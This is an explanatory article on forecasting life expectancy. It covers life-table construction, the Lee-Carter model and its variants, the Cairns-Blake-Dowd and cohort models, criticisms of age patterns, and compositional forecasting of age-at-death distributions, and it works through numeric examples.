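# Life expectancy forecasting and its sensitivity to the choice of mortality model

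## Life tables, life expectancy and what is forecast

Life expectancy forecasting estimates how long people will live, on average, in future years. Forecasters look for a regular pattern of change in past records of deaths and populations and carry it forward. Booth and Tickle call this extrapolation in their 2008 review, *Mortality Modelling and Forecasting*, and find that most methods are based on it. The alternatives are expert opinion and explanation from known causes, such as the effect of smoking on lung cancer. Forecasters can extrapolate the death rate at each age, the distribution of deaths over age, or life expectancy itself, and the forecast depends in part on which they choose.

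The main users of life expectancy forecasts are pension systems, insurers and statistical offices. Statistical offices need future death rates to project the size and age of the population, and insurers need them to price annuities, contracts that pay an income until the holder dies. By law, the Dutch government sets the state pension age five years ahead from the forecast life expectancy of 65-year-olds, and raises it by eight months for every additional year (Statistics Netherlands, *State pension age*). A forecast one year too high would make people wait about eight months too long for their pension. Errors also affect company pensions. Kiff, Kisser and colleagues (2012) estimated in *The Impact of Longevity Improvements on U.S. Corporate Defined Benefit Pension Plans* that each extra year of life expectancy raises the liabilities of private US plans by about 3 to 4 percent, or as much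 as $84 billion.

### Building a life table

A life table shows how a hypothetical group of births would die out under a given set of death rates. Published tables often start with 100,000 births, but starting with 1 turns every count into a share and changes nothing else. The table has a row for each age, and the demographer fills in its columns one after another.

A life table starts from the death rate at each age x, written m_x, which is the number of deaths at that age divided by the person-years lived at that age. A person who is alive for the whole year contributes one person-year, and a person who dies halfway through contributes half. If 1,000 people reach their 70th birthday and 20 die before their 71st, on average halfway through the year, together they live 980 + 10 = 990 person-years, so the death rate is 20/990, or 0.0202.

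The next column is the probability of dying, q_x, the chance that someone who reaches age x dies before age x+1. For the same 1,000 people it is 20/1,000, or 0.0200. To get from the rate to the probability, the demographer needs one more quantity, a_x, the average fraction of the year lived by those who die at age x:

q_x = m_x / (1 + (1 − a_x) × m_x)

The formula follows from counting person-years. People who die at age x lose on average 1 − a_x of the year, so those who reach age x live on average 1 − (1 − a_x) × q_x of that year. Dividing q_x by this average gives m_x, and solving for q_x gives the formula. The *Methods Protocol for the Human Mortality Database* (Wilmoth, Andreev and colleagues, 2021), the technical manual of the main international collection of life tables, sets a_x to one half at every age except 0. Infant deaths cluster soon after birth, so its formulas put a_0 at about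 0.14 where infant mortality is low. The difference between the death rate and the probability of dying hardly matters at age 70 but is substantial among the very old, where a rate of 0.40 corresponds to a probability of 0.33.

The remaining columns need only multiplication and addition. Survivors, l_x, are the share of the births still alive at age x. The column starts at l_0 = 1, and each year's survivors are those of the year before who did not die:

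l_(x+1) = l_x × (1 − q_x)

Life-table deaths, d_x, are the share of the births who die at age x:

d_x = l_x × q_x

Everyone dies at some age, so over all ages these shares sum to one. Life expectancy at birth, e_0, is then the average age at death, with each age weighted by the share who die there:

e_0 = sum over all ages of d_x × (x + a_x)

Wilmoth and colleagues calculate the same number differently. They work out the person-years lived at each age, l_x − (1 − a_x) × d_x, and add them up. The total for all ages, divided by the one birth the table starts with, is life expectancy at birth. The total from age 65 onwards, divided by the survivors at 65, is remaining life expectancy at 65, which matters most for pensions. The table has a row for each single year of age up to 109 and a final open-ended row for everyone aged 110 or over, with a probability of dying of 1.

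### An example with three age groups

A life table with three rows shows how the columns fit together. Suppose the age groups are under 60, 60 to 79, and 80 or over. The average ages at death within these groups are 45, 71 and 88, and the probabilities of dying within them are 0.20, 0.50 and 1.

| Age group | Death rate | Probability of dying | Survivors at start of group | Life-table deaths | Average age at death | Years added to life expectancy |
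|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.0035 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 45 | 9.0 |
| 60 to 79 | 0.0323 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 71 | 28.4 |
| 80 or over | 0.1250 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 88 | 35.2 |

A fifth of newborns die before age 60, leaving 0.80 alive. Half of these survivors, 0.40 of all newborns, die before 80, and the other 0.40 die later. The average ages at death in the three groups are 45, 71 and 88, so life expectancy is 0.20 × 45 + 0.40 × 71 + 0.40 × 88 = 72.6 years.

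Person-years give the same answer. The 0.80 who reach 60 each live 60 years before that age, and the 0.20 who die earlier live 45 years on average, for a total of 57 person-years. Adding the 12.4 person-years lived between 60 and 80 and the 3.2 lived after 80 gives 72.6. Dividing the deaths in each age group by its person-years gives the death rates in the table, which are 0.20/57, 0.40/12.4 and 0.40/3.2.

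Life expectancy at birth is lower than the average age at death of those who reach old age. The 80% of people who survive to 60 live another 15.6 person-years per birth, or 19.5 years per survivor. They therefore die at 79.5 on average, almost seven years later than the average for all births.

### Working backwards through the columns

A demographer can start from any age-specific column of the life table and calculate the others. For example, if the life-table deaths are 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40, subtracting them one by one from 1 gives the survivors, 0.80 at age 60 and 0.40 at age 80. Dividing the deaths in each age group by the survivors at its start gives the probabilities of dying. If only the survivors are known, subtracting each value from the one before it gives the deaths. Calculating the death rates also requires the average ages at death, because person-years depend on when in the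 interval people die.

Life expectancy is the exception, as *The impact of the choice of life table statistics when forecasting mortality* (Bergeron-Boucher, Kjærgaard and colleagues, 2019) points out, because many different life tables have the same life expectancy. If the shares of deaths in the three groups were 0.115, 0.615 and 0.27, with the same average ages, life expectancy would still be 72.6 years, but far fewer people would die young and far fewer would live past 80. A forecaster who extrapolates only life expectancy therefore needs another source for the age pattern.

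The columns also have different limits. A death rate cannot be negative but can exceed 1, whereas a probability of dying must lie between 0 and 1. The number of survivors can only decrease with age. Life-table deaths have a fixed total, so a fall at one age requires a rise at another. If the share dying before 60 dropped from 0.20 to 0.15, the combined share in the two older groups would have to rise by 0.05. In any single year the four columns describe the same mortality, but a model that extends one of them in a straight line over time generally produces curved paths for the others.

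### Period and cohort life expectancy

A life table needs a death rate for every age. Period life expectancy uses the death rates of one calendar year and is the average length of life if those rates applied for a whole lifetime. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of the people born in one year, calculated using the death rate at each age in the year they reach that age.

The UK's Office for National Statistics illustrated the difference in May 2026 with twins born in 2000. The sister, aged 26, has a period life expectancy of 58.0 more years, based on the 2026 death rates at age 26 and every later age. Her cohort life expectancy is 62.6 more years, based on the rate at 26 in 2026, the rate at 27 in 2027 and so on. The gap is wider at birth because a newborn has more years in which death rates can improve. Girls born in the UK in 2024 have a period life expectancy of 83.3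 years and a cohort life expectancy of 90.2; for boys the figures are 79.4 and 86.9.

Period and cohort life expectancy would agree only if death rates never changed. In a 2023 explainer, the Office for National Statistics estimated the gap at around 8 to 10 years for people born in England and Wales between 1950 and 2000. If mortality keeps falling, period life expectancy will be much too low as a prediction for today's babies.

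Period life expectancy for a past year uses only the death rates observed in that year, so it is a good measure to check forecasts against. Cohort life expectancy for people still alive always includes a forecast, and for a newborn it is almost entirely forecast. Wilmoth and colleagues therefore calculate cohort tables only for generations that have died out or have at most 1 percent of their lifetime person-years left to live. A forecast of "life expectancy in 2050" usually means the period figure, which is the average length of life implied by the death rates of 2050.

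### The Human Mortality Database

Most researchers who compare forecasting models take their data from the Human Mortality Database, a free online collection of death rates and life tables. It covers almost 40 countries or areas, including nearly all of Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Australia and Chile. The database includes only populations with virtually complete death registration and census data, so most of them are relatively wealthy. Findings about forecasting models based on these data apply primarily to such countries.

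Its staff calculate every table by the same procedure. They collect births, deaths and population counts, estimate the person-years lived at each age, divide deaths by person-years, and build the life table from the resulting rates. They estimate person-years because national statistics do not follow each individual. In a small example from Wilmoth and colleagues, a few people live a total of 1.1 person-years at a given age and one of them dies, which gives a death rate of 0.91. Averaging the population at the start and end of the year instead gives 1.5 person-years and a rate of 0.67. Such discrepancies are generally small in large populations.

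Data are less reliable at the highest ages. So few people are alive that observed death rates fluctuate erratically, and Wilmoth and colleagues replace them with a smooth curve, starting somewhere between ages 80 and 95 depending on the number of deaths. Some people also overstate their age, and the database's methods remove only part of the resulting error. Forecasts based on these tables therefore start from figures for the very old that are partly the product of a model.

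### Fitting, forecasting and measuring the error

The fitting period is the span of past years used to estimate a model. The forecast horizon is the number of years between the last observation used and the year forecast. Researchers test a model's predictions by leaving recent years out of the fitting period, forecasting them, and comparing the forecasts with the recorded values. In one test, Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues fitted models to 1960–1999 and compared their forecasts for 2000–2014 with recorded life expectancies. The horizon for 2014 was 15 years.

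Such tests matter because a close fit to past data is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Booth and Tickle warn against choosing a model for long-term forecasting by how well it fits the past. They also cite a rule of thumb that the data series should be longer than the forecast horizon, preferably two to three times as long. By that rule, a 50-year forecast needs more than 50 years of data, and preferably 100 to 150.

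Jump-off rates are the death rates from which a forecast starts. A model seldom reproduces the last observed year exactly, so the forecaster has to choose which rates to start from. Stoeldraijer, van Duin and colleagues (2018), in *Comparing strategies for matching mortality forecasts to the most recently observed data*, compared three options: the model's fitted rates for the final year, the rates observed in that year, and an average of the last few observed years. If the forecast starts from fitted rates that are too high, life expectancy appears to drop in the first forecast year purely because of the model's misfit.

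Two measures of error recur throughout the literature. The root mean square error (RMSE) is the typical size of a forecast's errors, with large errors weighted more heavily. Bias is the average signed error, which shows whether forecasts run too high or too low. With n forecasts,

RMSE = √[ sum of (forecast − observed)² / n ]

Bias = sum of (forecast − observed) / n

Suppose a forecaster predicts life expectancies of 81.0, 82.0 and 83.0 years for dates 5, 10 and 15 years ahead, and the outcomes are 81.2, 82.4 and 84.2. The errors are −0.2, −0.4 and −1.2 years. The bias, or mean error, is −0.6, so the forecasts were too low on average. The RMSE is 0.74, which is higher than the mean absolute error of 0.6 because squaring gives the largest error more weight. If the last error had been +1.2, the RMSE would still be 0.74 but the bias would be +0.2, because positive and negative errors partly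 cancel. The sign of the bias also depends on the quantity being forecast, since predicting death rates that are too high gives a life expectancy that is too low.

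## Models that extrapolate death rates

A rate-based model extrapolates past death rates, or probabilities of dying, and builds a life table from the result. The simplest version fits a straight line to the logarithm of past death rates at each age and continues the line. Using logarithms keeps the forecast rates above zero, and a straight line means that the rate falls by the same percentage every year. However, treating every age separately requires extending about a hundred trends, and the forecasts for neighbouring ages can diverge. In 1992 Ronald Lee and Lawrence Carter proposed summarising the changes in death rates at all ages in a single yearly number and forecasting only that number. Many statistical offices now extrapolate mortality, and Stoeldraijer and colleagues describe the Lee-Carter method as the most used for this purpose.

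### The Lee-Carter model

The model is

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b(x) × k(t) + error

Here m(x,t) is the death rate at age x in year t, and ln is the natural logarithm. The term a(x) is the average of the log death rate at age x over the fitting period. The a(x) values follow the usual pattern of mortality by age, which starts high at birth, is lowest in childhood and rises through adult life. (The term a(x) is unrelated to a_x in the life-table formulas, which is the fraction of the year lived by those who die.) The time index k(t) measures the level of mortality in year t and falls as mortality falls. The term b(x) measures how strongly the death rate at age x responds to the time index. If b(x) is 0.09 for infants and 0.05 for people in their late teens, a fall of one unit in the time index lowers the infant death rate by about 9 percent and the late-teenage rate by about 5 percent. The error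 is the part of the log death rate that the other terms don't explain.

Rodríguez, in *The Lee-Carter Model*, repeats Lee and Carter's calculation for the United States. The data are death rates for 19 age groups in the 55 years from 1933 to 1987, arranged as a grid of 1,045 logarithms with a row for each age group and a column for each year. The average of each row gives a(x), which Rodríguez subtracts from the row. A singular value decomposition then splits the remaining grid into a sum of simpler grids, each the product of one column and one row of numbers, and ranks them by how much of the remaining grid each accounts for. Lee and Carter keep only the top-ranked one, because no other single product fits that grid more closely in squared error. Its column gives b(x) and its row gives k(t). The model therefore summarizes the 1,045 logarithms with 93 numbers (19 values of a, 19 of b and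 55 of k).

Different parameter values can give the same fitted death rates. Doubling every b(x) and halving every k(t) leaves the rates unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every k(t) and subtracting b(x) times that constant from a(x). Lee and Carter therefore require the b(x) values to sum to one and the k(t) values to sum to zero. These constraints fix the scale and level of the index and do not affect the forecast death rates.

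The single index captures more of the variation in death rates in some populations than in others. Girosi and King (2007) found in *Understanding the Lee-Carter Mortality Forecasting Method* that it captured 98 percent of the variation in men's all-cause death rates in Japan, 93 percent in the United States and 90 percent in France, but 70 percent in Denmark and 57 percent in Iceland. The share was usually much lower for single causes of death, such as 37 percent for homicide in Sweden. Lee and Carter designed the method for all-cause mortality in the United States and did not recommend it for routine use on single causes.

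After the decomposition, Lee and Carter adjust the time index. The decomposition treats a 10 percent error at age 10 as seriously as a 10 percent error at age 80, although far more people die at 80, so the fitted rates can imply the wrong number of deaths. For each year they keep a(x) and b(x) fixed and look for the value of k(t) at which the deaths implied by the model equal the deaths recorded:

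deaths in year t = sum over ages of population(x,t) × exp[a(x) + b(x) × k(t)]

Girosi and King point out that this equation is certain to have exactly one solution only if all the b(x) values have the same sign. If mortality has risen at some ages and fallen at others, it may have two solutions or none, though this is rare for all-cause mortality. A later method avoids the adjustment by treating the number of deaths at each age as a random count and choosing the a, b and k values that make the recorded counts most likely.

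### From the time index to a life expectancy

Lee and Carter forecast the time index as a random walk with drift:

k(t) = k(t−1) + d + random error

Each year the index moves by a constant amount d, the drift, plus a random shock. The central forecast is a straight line, and the range of uncertainty around it widens with the horizon. The usual estimate of the drift is the average yearly change over the fitting period,

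d = [k(last year) − k(first year)] / (number of years − 1)

so the slope depends only on the first and last values of the index. One unusual year at either end can tilt the whole forecast. Unusual years in between matter less, although Lee and Carter still added a separate term for the influenza epidemic of 1918.

*Thirty years on* (Basellini, Camarda and Booth, 2023) describes the index as almost invariably linear. But *A Mortality Model for Multi-populations* (2020) cites evidence that a trend with a break in the 1970s may fit Canada, England and the United States better.

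Death rates can be calculated directly from a forecast of the index k. In Rodríguez's example, k is −11.05 in 1989 and drifts by −0.365 a year, so the central forecast for 2050, 61 years later, is −11.05 − 61 × 0.365 = −33.3. For infants, a(x) is −3.64 and b(x) is 0.091, so the log death rate in 2050 is −3.64 − 0.091 × 33.3, or about −6.68. Taking the exponential gives a death rate of 1.3 per 1,000 person-years, compared with 9.6 in 1989. Repeating the calculation at every age gives the full set of death rates needed to build a life table for 2050.

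Suppose the death rates in the previous section's three-row life table are those of the jump-off year, the b values are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the time index falls by 0.04 a year. After 25 years it has fallen by 1, which multiplies the three death rates by exp(−0.5), exp(−0.3) and exp(−0.2), or 0.61, 0.74 and 0.82.

| Age group | Death rate now | Death rate in 25 years | Probability of dying | Survivors at start of group | Life-table deaths | Average age at death |
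|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.0035 | 0.0021 | 0.124 | 1.000 | 0.124 | 45 |
| 60 to 79 | 0.0323 | 0.0239 | 0.393 | 0.876 | 0.345 | 71 |
| 80 or over | 0.1250 | 0.1023 | 1 | 0.532 | 0.532 | 89.8 |

People who reach 80 now live another 9.8 years on average (1/0.1023) instead of 8, which raises the average age at death in the oldest group to 89.8. Life expectancy is 0.124 × 45 + 0.345 × 71 + 0.532 × 89.8, or 77.8 years when calculated from unrounded figures, up from 72.6 at the start. Another 25 years with the same drift would add 4.7 years, slightly less than the first 25 did.

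In such a forecast, the death rate at each age falls at its own constant pace. In the central forecast the log death rate at age x changes by b(x) × d each year, and neither number depends on the year, so the rate of mortality improvement is always 1 − exp[b(x) × d]. With the US estimates it is 3.3 percent a year for infants and 1.8 percent a year at ages 15 to 19, in both 1990 and 2050. *Lifespan Disparity as an Additional Indicator for Evaluating Mortality Forecasts* notes that if improvement moves to progressively higher ages, holding the earlier age pattern fixed may lead to errors in forecasts of both the average length of life and how much lifespans vary.

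### Changing the fitting period and the starting rates

Ronald Lee and Timothy Miller revisited the method in 2001 and found two faults. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues (2006), in *Lee-Carter mortality forecasting*, summarise their evidence. When Lee and Miller fitted the model to US data for 1900–1989 and forecast 1990–1997, the forecasts were biased, mainly because the fitted death rates for 1989 did not match the actual ones. The mismatch was worth 0.6 years of life expectancy before the forecast had even begun. They removed it by starting from the observed rates of the last year:

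forecast m(x, T+h) = observed m(x, T) × exp[b(x) × d × h]

where T is the last year of data and h is the forecast horizon. In Rodríguez's forecast of 2013 from 1989, the same correction removes a visible error for young adults.

The other fault was that the age pattern of improvement differed between 1900–1950 and 1950–1995, so a single b(x) for the whole century described neither period. Lee and Miller therefore fitted the model only to data from 1950 onwards. They also adjusted k(t) to match each year's life expectancy rather than its total deaths, which removed the need for population data.

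Heather Booth, John Maindonald and Len Smith found a related problem in Australia. Between 1907 and 1999 the time index k(t) did not follow a straight line, and the age pattern of improvement changed. Their 2002 variant chooses the fitting period from the data. For each possible starting year, they compare the model's fit when k(t) must follow a straight line with its fit when k(t) is free, and they pick a start after which the straight line worsens the fit only slightly. They also adjust k(t) to match the age distribution of deaths rather than the total number.

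The chosen periods can be very short. When Booth, Hyndman and colleagues applied this rule to ten countries with data ending in 1985, the starting years ranged from 1962 to 1976, leaving only ten years of data for Canadian women and Swedish men. They then forecast 15 years ahead, although the rule of thumb in the previous section is that the data should cover at least the length of the forecast. The variant provides a straight, recent trend, but using it in such cases means assuming that a decade is enough to establish that trend.

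### Smoothing and more than one index

Rob Hyndman and Shahid Ullah changed more of the machinery. In the original model an accidental bump in b(x) at one age stays in the forecast, and any movement that the single index misses counts as error. Hyndman and Ullah first smooth the death rates over age in each year and then keep several pairs of b and k:

ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b1(x) × k1(t) + b2(x) × k2(t) + … + error

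Additional pairs can capture, for example, a period when mortality fell among children but stagnated among middle-aged men. Booth, Hyndman and colleagues used six pairs and forecast each index with a method that gradually flattens its trend, so improvement at a given age need not continue at a constant rate. The approach can also give less weight to years of war or epidemic. Piet de Jong and Leonie Tickle made a smaller change, keeping one time index but forcing the a and b values to vary smoothly with age.

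These extensions are harder to interpret. A forecaster can judge whether a single index's past decline is likely to continue, but it is less clear what a fourth or fifth index represents or why its trend should persist.

### Coherent forecasts for related populations

Lee-Carter forecasts made separately for men and women, or for neighbouring countries, diverge over time. If the death rate at some age falls by 1 percent a year among men and 2 percent among women, the ratio of the male to the female rate will be 1.7 times its starting value after 50 years and 2.8 times after 100. The model sets no biological or social limit on this ratio. A coherent forecast keeps the death rates of related populations from diverging without limit.

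Nan Li and Ronald Lee proposed the standard method in 2005. They fit one Lee-Carter model to the whole group and then add a separate term for each population i:

ln m(x,t,i) = a(x,i) + B(x) × K(t) + b(x,i) × k(t,i) + error

The common index K(t) follows a random walk with drift, which produces the long-run decline in death rates shared by all populations. Each population's own index k(t,i) follows a process that returns to a constant level. For instance, if nine-tenths of any deviation remains after each year, half of it is gone in about seven years. Death rates can differ in level between populations and diverge for a while, but in the long run the ratio between them at each age settles at a constant.

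The forecast then depends on which populations the forecaster groups together. *Coherent Lee-Carter Method with Smoothing and Adjusting for Lifespan Disparity* calls that choice arbitrary. The choice greatly affects forecasts for countries that have lagged behind. Mortality in Russia and several other Eastern European countries has improved more slowly at several stages of life than in low-mortality countries, according to *Mortality and life expectancy forecast for (comparatively) high mortality countries*. Grouping such a country with Western Europe assumes that the gap will stop growing, whereas a separate forecast lets it widen indefinitely.

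### Cohort effects and probabilities of dying

All the models so far describe mortality by age and calendar year. Some patterns instead follow people from one age to the next. In Britain, people born between about 1925 and 1945 had faster improvements than the generations on either side of them, first in middle age and later in old age. In a Lee-Carter model this pattern ends up in the error, because b(x) belongs to an age, not to a generation. Arthur Renshaw and Steven Haberman added a term for year of birth in 2006:

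ln m(x,t) = a(x) + b1(x) × k(t) + b2(x) × g(t−x) + error

Here t−x is the year of birth and g is an index with one value for each generation. People who will be old in the next few decades are already adults, so their values of g can be estimated from the data. For generations not yet born, the forecaster must also extrapolate g. Booth and Tickle considered the approach promising in 2008, but the model is difficult to estimate. Because year of birth is year minus age, the fitting procedure can shift a trend from k to g with little loss of fit, and a small change in the data can noticeably change the forecast.

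The main model of probabilities of dying comes from Andrew Cairns, David Blake and Kevin Dowd, who published it in 2006 with pensions and annuities in mind. It covers only older ages, where the probability of dying rises with age in a very regular way. For each year they draw a straight line over age through the logarithm of the odds of dying:

ln[ q(x,t) / (1 − q(x,t)) ] = k1(t) + k2(t) × (x − average age)

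The odds are the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving, and using them keeps every forecast probability between 0 and 1. The index k1 is the height of the line, and k2 is its slope. Both follow random walks with drift, and their shocks may be correlated.

Suppose the average age is 75, k1 is −3.2 and k2 is 0.10. The probability of dying is then 1.5 percent at 65 and 10.0 percent at 85. If k1 falls to −3.5 and k2 rises to 0.105, the probabilities fall to 1.0 and 7.9 percent, a drop of 29 percent at 65 but only 20 percent at 85. When the slope, k2, rises, mortality thus improves proportionally more for the younger old than for the oldest.

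The Cairns-Blake-Dowd model has no a(x) or b(x) to estimate, and because each year's curve is a straight line, its forecasts never become jagged across ages. Its two indices also allow mortality at 65 and at 85 to move somewhat independently, whereas the single Lee-Carter index makes them move together. But a straight line cannot reproduce infant mortality or the rise in deaths in the late teens, so the model can forecast remaining life expectancy at 65 but not, by itself, life expectancy at birth.

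### The criticism from Girosi and King

Federico Girosi and Gary King argued in a 2007 paper that Lee-Carter is a restricted version of a simpler model, a random walk with drift for each age. Substituting the random walk for k into the Lee-Carter equation makes the log death rate at each age equal to the previous year's value, plus a constant b(x) × d, plus shocks. A forecaster could estimate the drifts directly, without any decomposition, by drawing a line from the first observed log death rate at each age through the last one.

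The two models differ in how they treat random shocks. In the simpler model, shocks at different ages can be correlated in any way. Lee-Carter allows only shocks that are independent from age to age and shocks that hit all ages at once in proportion to b(x). The age groups whose mortality has been falling fastest must therefore also receive the largest common shocks. Girosi and King saw no clear reason why this should be true.

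If Lee-Carter's assumptions are true, both methods recover the right trends on average, and Lee-Carter probably does so more precisely. If they are false, Lee-Carter is generally biased. Its decomposition finds the direction in which death rates vary most, but doesn't distinguish a steady trend from large random swings. In a simulation with two age groups, where random shocks were 20 times as large in one group as in the other, the Lee-Carter forecast started in the wrong direction.

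The evidence does not clearly show that more complicated models forecast more accurately. Booth and Tickle report that in 1997 William Bell applied a random walk with drift to each age separately, and that its forecasts were at least as accurate as those from Lee-Carter and other complex methods. Bell tested short-term US forecasts, and Girosi and King knew of no equivalent test over long horizons.

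Their other objection concerns the shape of mortality over age, and it applies to both models. Since b(x) differs between ages, the forecast lines for different ages are not parallel. Lines that are not parallel must eventually fan out, even if they first converge and cross. Girosi and King proved the point by measuring how jagged the forecast becomes relative to the average age profile. Adding up the squared differences between neighbouring ages gives

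jaggedness in year t = k(t)² × sum over ages of [b(x) − b(x−1)]²

In the Lee-Carter model, each age's sensitivity to the mortality index k(t) is fixed, so the jaggedness of departures from the average age profile grows with the square of k(t). Because the k values sum to zero over the fitting period, a steadily falling index is already negative when the forecast starts, and the departures grow as it falls further. This happens however k is forecast, as long as it keeps falling. In one forecast for New Zealand men, fitted to data up to 2000, 20-year-olds eventually die at a higher rate than 40-year-olds.

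The problem can take a long time to appear, as it does in the US estimates. In 1989 the fitted infant death rate was about 14 times the rate at ages 15 to 19. In the forecast, infant mortality falls by 3.3 percent a year and late-teenage mortality by 1.8 percent, so the ratio drops to about 6 by 2050 and the two rates cross around 2165.

### Rotating the age pattern

Ronald Lee himself later accepted that the age pattern goes wrong over long horizons. Li, Lee and Gerland (2013), in *Extending the Lee-Carter Method to Model the Rotation of Age Patterns*, wanted to project mortality to 2100 for the United Nations and quoted Girosi and King's objection. They fitted the standard model to the 20 populations with the highest life expectancy and projected it to 2098. In five of them, including Spain and Finland, the projected death rate was lower for infants than for 15-to-19-year-olds. In 2008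 the typical infant rate was about 11 times the rate for that older group. They knew of no population where infants had actually had the lower rate, and they argued from evolutionary theory that mortality should remain lowest in the teens.

They traced the problem to a trend that a constant b(x) cannot follow. In low-mortality countries improvement has been slowing at young ages and speeding up at old ages, which they call rotation. Their attempts to estimate the rotation statistically at every age had failed, because it is subtle and differs between countries, so they imposed it by a rule. They first construct an ultimate age pattern in which everyone under 65 improves at the same rate. Because the b(x) values must still sum to one, lowering them for children raises them for the old. The forecast then moves gradually from the historical pattern to the ultimate one:

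B(x,t) = (1 − w) × historical b(x) + w × ultimate b(x)

The weight w is 0 until life expectancy reaches 80, then rises along a smooth curve to 1 at 102. It rises fastest at the beginning, reaching about 0.35 at 85 and 0.71 at 91. Li and colleagues chose 102 because it brought the average ratio of infant to late-teenage mortality in 2098 to 7.8, close to the 7.7 at which a simple model of past ratios levels off. They acknowledged that other models or periods would give a different ultimate level.

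The rotation leaves the forecast of life expectancy at birth unchanged, because Li and colleagues take that number from the ordinary Lee-Carter model and then recalculate the time index so that the rotated rates reproduce it. Slower improvement among the young has to be offset by faster improvement among the old, so the same life expectancy at birth comes with a higher life expectancy at 65. The model projected that the United States would reach 80 years only in 2028, so its death rates for 2048 are almost identical with and without rotation. Japan was already at 82.7 years in 2008, so the change begins at once.

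Defenders of Lee-Carter can also point out that the simpler alternative, a separate random walk for each age, has the same problem, since Girosi and King's proof covers it too. Booth and Tickle warn that forecasting each age independently may produce implausible age patterns, especially in the long term. Li and colleagues maintain that the standard method has given satisfactory results over about 50 years in countries with reliable data and normal conditions. Camarda and Basellini (2021), in *Smoothing, decomposing and forecasting mortality rates*, address the jaggedness directly by splitting mortality into childhood, early-adult and old-age components and fitting a smooth Lee-Carter model to each.

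An implausible age pattern affects life expectancy at birth less than its appearance on a graph suggests. Under the US forecast for 2050, about 1.3 in 1,000 infants die. If the true figure were twice as high, life expectancy would be only about 0.1 years lower. An error in how fast death rates fall at ages 70 to 90, where most deaths now occur, would affect life expectancy far more, and a forecast with a smooth age pattern can contain that error as easily as one with a jagged pattern.

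## Models that extrapolate the distribution of life-table deaths

A deaths-based model extrapolates the share of a life table's newborns who die at each age. As mortality falls, the shares dying in infancy and middle age shrink and the shares dying in the late eighties and nineties grow. The distribution also shows how widely ages at death are spread, which is hard to see in a list of death rates. Basellini and Camarda (2020), in *A Three-Component Approach to Model and Forecast Age-at-Death Distributions*, calculated that the middle half of deaths among Swiss men spanned 19.6 years in 1950 and 14.2 in 2016, while the most common age at death rose.

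A forecaster cannot simply extend the trend in each share. Suppose that 25 years ago the shares in the three-row life table were 0.30, 0.42 and 0.28, and that they are now 0.20, 0.40 and 0.40. Straight lines through these values keep the total at one, but the share dying before 60 reaches zero in 50 years and then turns negative. Extending the logarithms linearly keeps every share positive, but in 25 years the shares are 0.133, 0.381 and 0.571, which sum to 1.086, or nearly 109 deaths per 100 births. Lee-Carter avoids this problem because death rates at different ages have no fixed total, and the life-table formulas then convert any set of rates into deaths that sum to one.

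### Oeppen's method

In 2008, Jim Oeppen's *Coherent forecasting of multiple-decrement life tables* adapted the Lee-Carter model to life-table deaths. It used compositional data analysis (CoDa), a set of statistical methods that John Aitchison pioneered for shares that must sum to a fixed total. CoDa works with ratios between shares, which stay the same whether the shares add up to 1 or to 100,000.

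Bergeron-Boucher, Canudas-Romo and colleagues (2017), in *Coherent forecasts of mortality with compositional data analysis*, set out the procedure step by step, and Shang and Haberman (2019), in *Forecasting age distribution of death counts*, write the same steps in ordinary arithmetic. The forecaster begins with a grid of life-table deaths d(x,t), with a row for each year and a column for each age, and removes the average age pattern. For each age, a(x) is the geometric mean of the share over the n years of the fitting period, which is the exponential of the average logarithm:

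a(x) = exp[ (1/n) × sum over years of ln d(x,t) ]

Dividing each share by a(x) and rescaling each year's results to sum to one gives the departures from the average pattern:

f(x,t) = [d(x,t) / a(x)] / sum over ages of [d(x,t) / a(x)]

The next step is the centred log-ratio, the logarithm of each share divided by g(t), the geometric mean of all the shares in that year:

h(x,t) = ln[ f(x,t) / g(t) ]

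A share above that year's geometric mean has a positive log-ratio, and a share below it has a negative one. The log-ratios can take any value, so the forecaster can use standard statistical methods that would break down on the raw shares. A singular value decomposition, the same technique as in Lee-Carter, then extracts one main component:

h(x,t) = b(x) × k(t) + error

The b(x) values sum to zero over ages and the k(t) values sum to zero over years, so the model does not need the constraints that Lee and Carter had to impose. Only the sign is undetermined, because reversing the signs of all b and k values gives the same fit. By convention, k is chosen to rise over time.

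The forecaster extends k(t) with a time-series model. For Japan, Oeppen chose one in which the slope of the trend can itself change. Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues used a random walk with drift in which one year's shock also affects the next year's change. Two further formulas turn the forecast index back into shares. The first reverses the logarithm and rescales, and the second puts back the average age pattern and rescales again:

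f(x,t) = exp[b(x) × k(t)] / sum over ages of exp[b(x) × k(t)]

d(x,t) = f(x,t) × a(x) / sum over ages of [f(x,t) × a(x)]

Bergeron-Boucher and colleagues also correct the jump-off level. They first smooth the observed shares in the last year of data, so that random variation in that year does not carry into the forecast. They then multiply each forecast share by the ratio of the smoothed to the fitted share in that year, and rescale again. The forecast deaths give the survivors, death rates and life expectancy through the usual life-table formulas.

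### The three age groups again

The table applies the method to the shares from the start of this section. The log-ratio for deaths under 60 was 0.186 twenty-five years ago and is −0.186 now. If it falls by the same amount again, it will be −0.559 in 25 years.

| Age group | Share 25 years ago | Share now | Geometric mean, a(x) | Log-ratio now | Log-ratio in 25 years | Before rescaling | Forecast share |
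|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.245 | −0.186 | −0.559 | 0.140 | 0.123 |
| 60 to 79 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.410 | −0.008 | −0.024 | 0.400 | 0.351 |
| 80 or over | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.335 | 0.195 | 0.584 | 0.600 | 0.526 |

The column before rescaling is a(x) times the exponential of the forecast log-ratio. Its entries sum to 1.14, and dividing each by that total gives the forecast shares. Rescaling once at the end gives the same answer as rescaling at each step. If the average ages at death within the groups are constant at 45, 71 and 88, life expectancy was 68.0 years a quarter of a century ago, is 72.6 now and will be 76.8 in 25 years.

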